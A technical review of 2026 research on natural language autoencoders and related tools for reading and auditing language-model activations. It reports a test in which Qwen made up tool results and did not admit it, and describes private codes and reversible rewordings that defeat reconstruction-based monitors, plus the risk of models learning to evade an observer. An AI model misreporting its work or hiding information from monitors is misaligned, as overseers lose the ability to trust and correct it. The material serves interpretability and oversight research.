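A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together could develop steganography, a private code hidden in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by changing descriptions before the reconstructor received them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Cutting them to two or three sentences or removing contradictions lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove information.

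The tests make a code based on wording or order unlikely. Like the rewording proposed in 2022, however, they can't rule out a code based on which details the verbalizer invents. For instance, one description of the carrot poem quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text.

Such confabulation is common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Blank and colleagues that nearly every NLA description contains a claim contradicted by the surrounding text.

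The descriptions are more often right about a passage's general theme than about names or quotations, and their false details are usually related to the theme. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

The reconstructor gives a weak check on individual claims. On average, deleting a true claim increases the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim that fits the theme increases the error more than deleting an unrelated one, which suggests that a false detail can help reconstruction if it is close enough to the truth. All of these results concern claims about the text, which researchers can check, and they don't show how often claims about the network's internal reasoning are false.

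### What the method costs

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning stage raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about 576 GPU-hours. Training the activation oracle for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B took 90 GPU-hours on newer hardware.

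The researchers also tried starting an activation oracle from a trained verbalizer. After further training on Pan and colleagues' questions, the resulting oracles did better than one that started from plain Opus 4.6. But oracles that had first learned to reproduce the text before an activation often did about as well, with less compute. More reinforcement learning didn't reliably improve the oracles, and simple changes to a question's wording could raise or lower their scores by about ten per cent.

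## What accurate reconstruction leaves unproved, and attempted repairs, 2026

A high FVE means the reconstructor can closely approximate the original activation from the description. But the description can still contain false claims, leave out what an auditor needs, or misstate what the activation does. In 2026, several groups measured these problems and tried to fix them, some by changing the reader and others by changing the network it reads.

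### False claims that cost nothing

If a reconstruction depends on a claim, changing the claim should make the reconstruction worse. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on the public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time. The score was

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations they don't belong to. The unedited descriptions scored 0.84. Of 1,517 claims, only 2.1 per cent lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, but masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score mostly reflects the general subject of the passage.

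The real share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive and, in a control, detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Many of the details may also be missing from the activation, since probes were about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject. Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward rose because the verbalizer restructured its sentences, but the audit showed no improvement.

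A reconstruction score can't detect false wording at all if the reconstructor reverses it. Suppose the verbalizer writes "copyright" wherever it should write "trademark" and the other way round, and the reconstructor swaps them back. If V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ the swap, then

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that rewriting the descriptions in any consistent and reversible way does not change the reconstruction or any score based on it, even when the rewriting makes a reader get the subject wrong.

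The proof shows what is possible rather than what training usually produces, and the warm start and the style penalty both favour ordinary English. But Zhang and Turner came close to the proof's case in practice. They started an NLA from implausible descriptions, and it reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a standard NLA. A judge found 0.7 per cent of this NLA's claims plausible, against 7.6 per cent of the standard one's.

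Dingeto also found private codes in small NLAs trained on template sentences, where every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false wording. A reconstructor that had never trained with the same verbalizer was mostly unaffected by that wording but still used the true claims. Evidence for such codes in the public NLAs is weaker. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested a reconstructor from another model family on the descriptions from Qwen's NLA, and it did no worse than Qwen's own, though Gemma's own reconstructor had some advantage.

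The same paper measured how much a reader can learn from the descriptions. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account and eight false ones that changed one or two details. A judge then had to pick out the true account. Some false accounts look wrong even without evidence, so the measure is

gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (1 − score with shuffled evidence)

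A judge that read the conversation gained 92 to 100 per cent. A judge given the NLA's description instead gained 12 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, and one given an activation oracle's answer to a single general question gained 19 per cent. The descriptions helped much more in identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58 to 74 per cent for Qwen. The difference arises because training rewards a description for matching one activation, but never for ruling out a similar but false account.

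### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld make a more general argument. A description might include the claim that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the activation, while the second is about its function and may not be necessary for reconstruction. If someone deleted the second claim, or replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the edit moved the reconstructed vector.

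They think the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning rather than truth, because related false claims help reconstruction more than unrelated ones. Training also seems to put little pressure on accuracy, since false claims didn't become rarer as it went on.

The steering results are the main evidence on the other side. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description changed the network's rhyme, and changing "reward" to "penalty" made it choose more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld reply that an edited word selects a different region of activation space, and that the network's behaviour, not the reconstruction score, showed what the region does. They also say that the network may respond to the added vector as it would to a new sentence in the prompt.

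They are right about the score, which would have been the same without steering. But the odd-number result supports more than identification, because the edit did not mention odd numbers and the behaviour still changed in the direction the description implied. The result does not show whether the network was using that representation before the edit. If the vector works like a new instruction, it might have the same effect on an activation that had nothing to do with rewards. A control should therefore apply the vector to cases where the description did not refer to rewards.

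This control matters because steering can correct an answer even when the vector comes from a different problem. Gemma 3 27B was asked for the smallest n for which neither 2ⁿ + 1 nor 2ⁿ − 1 is prime, and it answered 561 instead of 6. The NLA description mentioned Carmichael numbers, of which 561 is the smallest, and this seemed to explain the mistake. Removing the reference and steering with the difference produced the correct answer. But across 65 such problems, steering with a problem's own vector corrected 11 answers and steering with a vector from a random other problem corrected 10, so disturbing the activation was apparently enough.

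Šekrst and Geld propose routinely checking explanations by editing and steering. If editing a claim in an explanation doesn't change the reconstruction, the claim counts as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare the result with what the claim predicts. The check works best for ordinary behaviour. Nobody may know what behaviour to expect from a hidden objective, which is the kind of case where auditors most want an NLA.

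### Calculations that a model doesn't write down

Mathematics problems that a model must answer immediately are a useful test, because any intermediate steps must happen inside the network. On the 123 easiest problems in one set of competition questions, Gemma's NLA descriptions mentioned 84 per cent of its correct answers just before it gave them. They singled out the answer only 42 per cent of the time, and often listed other numbers just as prominently. About 16 per cent of the descriptions before correct answers contained anything like a chain of reasoning, compared with only one of the 78 before wrong answers.

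These descriptions might also be guesses. When a language model that saw only the problem invented ten descriptions, the best one typically allowed as good a reconstruction as the real description.

The public NLAs are also too imprecise to capture such small differences. When only the price in a problem about cans of soup changed, the average activation across all versions was a better reconstruction than the NLA's for Qwen, Gemma and Llama, so the FVE within this narrow set was below zero. Even when an NLA has a high FVE on ordinary text, its remaining error can be larger than the difference between two versions of the same problem. Gemma's descriptions did reflect the changed number to some extent, so a large overall error doesn't rule out a useful signal.

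### Tests modelled on an audit

Bazzani and Mossing built tests around three questions that an auditor might ask about Qwen3-8B. One of these tests, described earlier, uses blogs, books and essays. For that test, they removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

Another test checks whether a misleading hint caused a mistake. Qwen sees 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marks the correct option, and in the last it marks a wrong one. The hint influenced Qwen if it chooses the marked option but answers correctly without the mark, and didn't if it gives the same wrong answer either way. There are 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty, and a judge has to use the NLA's description of the last square to tell the two kinds apart. An earlier test with the same squares only covered whether they marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text.

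The remaining test, for fabrication, gave Qwen a clerical task, such as looking up a licence, with a tool that didn't work. The researchers kept the cases in which Qwen reliably made up a result and didn't admit it. The judge checked the description for signs that the model represented the result as invented, such as the phrase "mock license records". It found such signs in only about 1 per cent of honest transcripts, but the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare designs.

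### More layers, more positions and a reward for true claims

A standard NLA reads one layer, but useful information may be clearer in another. For six secret words from the Taboo test, an NLA trained on layer 24 named the word more reliably when it received an earlier layer's activation. Bazzani and Mossing therefore gave the verbalizer the activations from layers 8 to 35 (28 vectors, or 114,688 numbers), while the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. Results improved on those six words and were about the same or better on the other tests. Making the reconstructor rebuild several layers gave no clear benefit.

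They next added information from earlier positions. An attention step combines all the earlier layer-24 activations into one vector:

z(t) = Σ aₛ W_V h(s), with aₛ proportional to exp(τ · cos(h(t), W_K h(s)))

Here s runs over the positions before t. The matrices W_K and W_V are learned, as is the number τ, so training determines which earlier positions count most. The extra vector helped with the period of a book but made little difference elsewhere.

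Supplying the last 12 activations directly had a similar effect, but the descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens, without a description, reached an FVE of 0.64. The full NLA reached about 0.8, so much of a good score could in principle come from quotation.

To reduce false claims, the researchers trained for 50 more iterations with a second reward. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and four possible continuations of the text, then gave the description a score s from 1 to 9. The added reward was β(s − 5)/4, with β set so that this term caused about half of the variation in the total reward. The share of correct claims about the text rose substantially. The main drawback was lower sensitivity to concepts injected into the activations.

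Using this reward throughout training worked badly, because it reduced false claims by making the descriptions vague. For example, when a passage announced a Korean-language event at a university, the standard NLA named several universities, apparently wrongly, while the NLA trained with the reward throughout described an academic event that probably involved students. Using the reward only in a short final phase raised vagueness just from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale.

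The judge ignores claims it can't check, including those about the model's inner state, so training doesn't directly reward or penalize the claims that would matter most in an audit. Accuracy about the text might carry over to them, but this experiment doesn't test that.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model to reconstruct the source text from the activation and a second, frozen model to answer questions from the reconstruction. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of a text's general meaning than the strongest earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of its details. People can inspect the reconstructed text, which makes mistakes easier to find. But because the answers depend entirely on that text, the method is better suited to finding out what a network read than how the network interpreted it.

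### When averaging destroys a signal and when it strengthens one

One way to make a long transcript cheaper to describe is to average the activations over a window of w positions:

h̄(t) = (1/w) × Σ h(t − i)/‖h(t − i)‖, with i from 0 to w − 1

With windows of 64, a 10,000-token transcript needs 157 descriptions instead of 10,000.

Bazzani and Mossing found that widening the window had opposite effects on two tests. In Taboo, the secret word was clearest at the start of the assistant's turn, and wider windows made it harder to recover. Signs of fabrication were about equally likely anywhere in the invented passage, and wider windows made them easier to find until the window extended beyond the passage.

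A simple model explains both results. Suppose a feature has strength s at m neighbouring positions, and unrelated content adds independent noise of size σ at every position. Averaging leaves the feature at full strength while the window stays inside the passage, but reduces the noise by a factor of √w. Once the window is wider than m, the feature shrinks too. The ratio of signal to noise is

(s/σ) × min(m, w)/√w

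With s = σ, this gives:

| Positions averaged | Feature at 1 position | Feature at 16 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 1 |

The best window for averaging activations is as long as the passage that contains the feature. In practice the gains are smaller, because neighbouring activations share a lot of unrelated content and an auditor often doesn't know how long the passage is. Training an NLA on a mixture of single activations and averages helped it recover secret words and injected concepts from wide windows.

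Auditors can also reduce the work by choosing which positions to read. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million descriptions and had a judge mark those about the threat under audit. A simple classifier that used only a token's place in the chat usually predicted where these descriptions would appear better than measurements of the network's activity did. On three of four datasets, reading its top-ranked 5 per cent of positions found at least one relevant description almost as often as reading all of them. The judge assessed only relevance, so the descriptions it marked could still be wrong.

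### Scores that fall while reconstruction improves

Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs for 500 iterations. Every test score improved a great deal in the first 100. Reconstruction continued to improve after that, and recovery of secret words and injected concepts mostly did too. But scores for the hint test and the age of a blog's author stayed roughly flat, and those for mathematical methods and the period of a book fell.

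They suggest that some information may not be in the activations at all, such as what the model would have done without the hint. This would explain why neither more training nor a wider input helped. (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points the other way for its own hint test. There a linear probe could tell whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.)

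The activations may contain other information that does little to improve reconstruction. As training continues, a description's limited space goes to whatever lowers the error most, and quoting the passage may lower it more than naming a mathematical method. Information from the extra layers has the same problem, because mentioning it brings a reward only if it helps rebuild layer 24.

Finally, the information may be useful for reconstruction, but the verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet. The steady improvement on secret words fits this explanation, and if it is right, longer training should help. The three explanations have different remedies, so a researcher can't tell from a single score whether to change the input, the reward or the amount of training.

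### Fine-tuned models and differences between activations

Auditors often need to examine a fine-tuned version of a model, and training a new NLA for each version would take a lot of compute. Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied the public NLAs to 20 Taboo versions of each of four models. The table gives the average change in FVE from the original model.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Taboo prompts |
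|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.08 | −0.31 |

Light fine-tuning caused little degradation except on Llama. But the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens.

Torrielli and colleagues tested whether the descriptions were still informative, using models that each hide a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") and verbalizers that had never trained on those models. When the models processed the same text, which contained none of the words, descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. Text inversion can't explain this difference. The result is some of the clearest evidence that an NLA can report something from the network's state, although a planted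 word is easier to recognise than a motive.

Subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's should isolate what fine-tuning changed. NLAs train only on whole activations, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues first checked whether NLAs can describe sums and differences of activations. They tested combinations such as "king − man + woman" and looked for "queen" in the description. At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of descriptions included the expected word, and they almost never included the subtracted one.

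Next, they gave an auditing agent NLA descriptions of the differences between Qwen2.5-7B and three versions trained on harmful advice. The agent's hypotheses averaged 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18 when it used an activation oracle and 3.55 when it used a method that needs no training. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. The descriptions usually began with the style of the text, such as a blog post, and the agent mistook this recurring detail for the main finding.

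Further training on differences helped in one case. The researchers added a bonus to the reconstruction reward whenever a description contained the right word. On models whose secret words were left out of training, Qwen's NLA then named the word in 35.8 per cent of descriptions, up from 9.2 per cent, and rarely named the wrong one. For Gemma 3 12B the figure rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent. The bonus also requires labels, and part of the appeal of NLAs was that they needed none.

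### Training the network to be readable

Dingeto's proposed repair leaves the reader alone and changes the target network. The method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers that read one of the network's layers during training. Training minimises

language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

over the weights of both the network and the classifiers, where w sets the balance. The network therefore learns to keep chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. To rule out a private arrangement between the network and these classifiers, Dingeto measured success only with new probes trained afterwards.

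A more obvious approach was to train the network to make its activations resemble their reconstructions, but this erased information. Anything the reconstruction left out counted as error, so training removed it from the activation.

On the template sentences, new probes read every chosen fact that the activation could contain, and language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats. New NLAs output these facts almost perfectly and developed no private codes. Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small language model, with the presence of certain words in the recent text as the chosen facts.

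| | Without RECAP | With RECAP, 64 words |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a new probe | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of words an NLA stated correctly | 0.06 | 0.44–0.46 |
| AUROC of a probe that checks the NLA's claims | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Next-token loss rose by about 0.010 nats per token, which is within the noise and lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by 1 per cent. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers that probability by 13 to 18 per cent. One early version with 512 words had a low classifier loss but produced nothing readable, because it could keep the loss low by always predicting that a rare word was absent.

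The NLA still reported much less than the probe could read, so RECAP is mainly useful in practice for checking descriptions. When an adversary replaced true words in a description with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the probe still detected the substitutions with an AUROC of 0.95. Without RECAP, the probe was no better than guessing. RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set.

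This limits the method's use against hidden motives, because someone has to choose the facts in advance and label them correctly, which is the original problem in eliciting latent knowledge. The method also needs access to training, and its effect fades within a few hundred steps of later fine-tuning unless the classifiers stay in use. Even then, a readable fact may not affect what the network does. In Dingeto's experiment, replacing the relevant activations barely changed the network's behaviour.

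### Training the network to answer about itself

The observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* trains on answers based on what the assistant does. For questions about future behaviour, the researchers sample five replies to a prompt and have another model write a question and answer about them. A fluent but false prediction therefore lowers the observer's reward, whereas in an NLA it may help reconstruction.

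| Method | Average AUROC on five tests |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant answers about itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A stronger model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

The observer and the assistant share weights, so training one can change the other. The researchers limited this by also training the model to keep its original replies. The assistant still became easier to monitor. Asking it directly scored 0.892 after this training, and the other methods also improved on average. The assistant may have become better at describing itself, or its behaviour or activations may have become easier to read, but the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

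A second training stage taught the observer to reason before answering. Some questions asked how likely a behaviour would be after a change to the prompt, and the reward depended on how close the stated probability came to the observed rate. This stage raised the observer's score with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823. That roughly matched the score of a much larger model that read the transcript, but was below the observer's score without reasoning.

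A correct prediction doesn't show that the observer reads internal states, since the observer may have learned a good general model of how the assistant behaves. The tests had yes/no answers, one had only 40 cases, and none involved a model trained to hide an objective. The researchers didn't test the accuracy of the observer's longer answers, where NLAs and activation oracles have the most trouble. They advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because that could teach the assistant to evade the observer.
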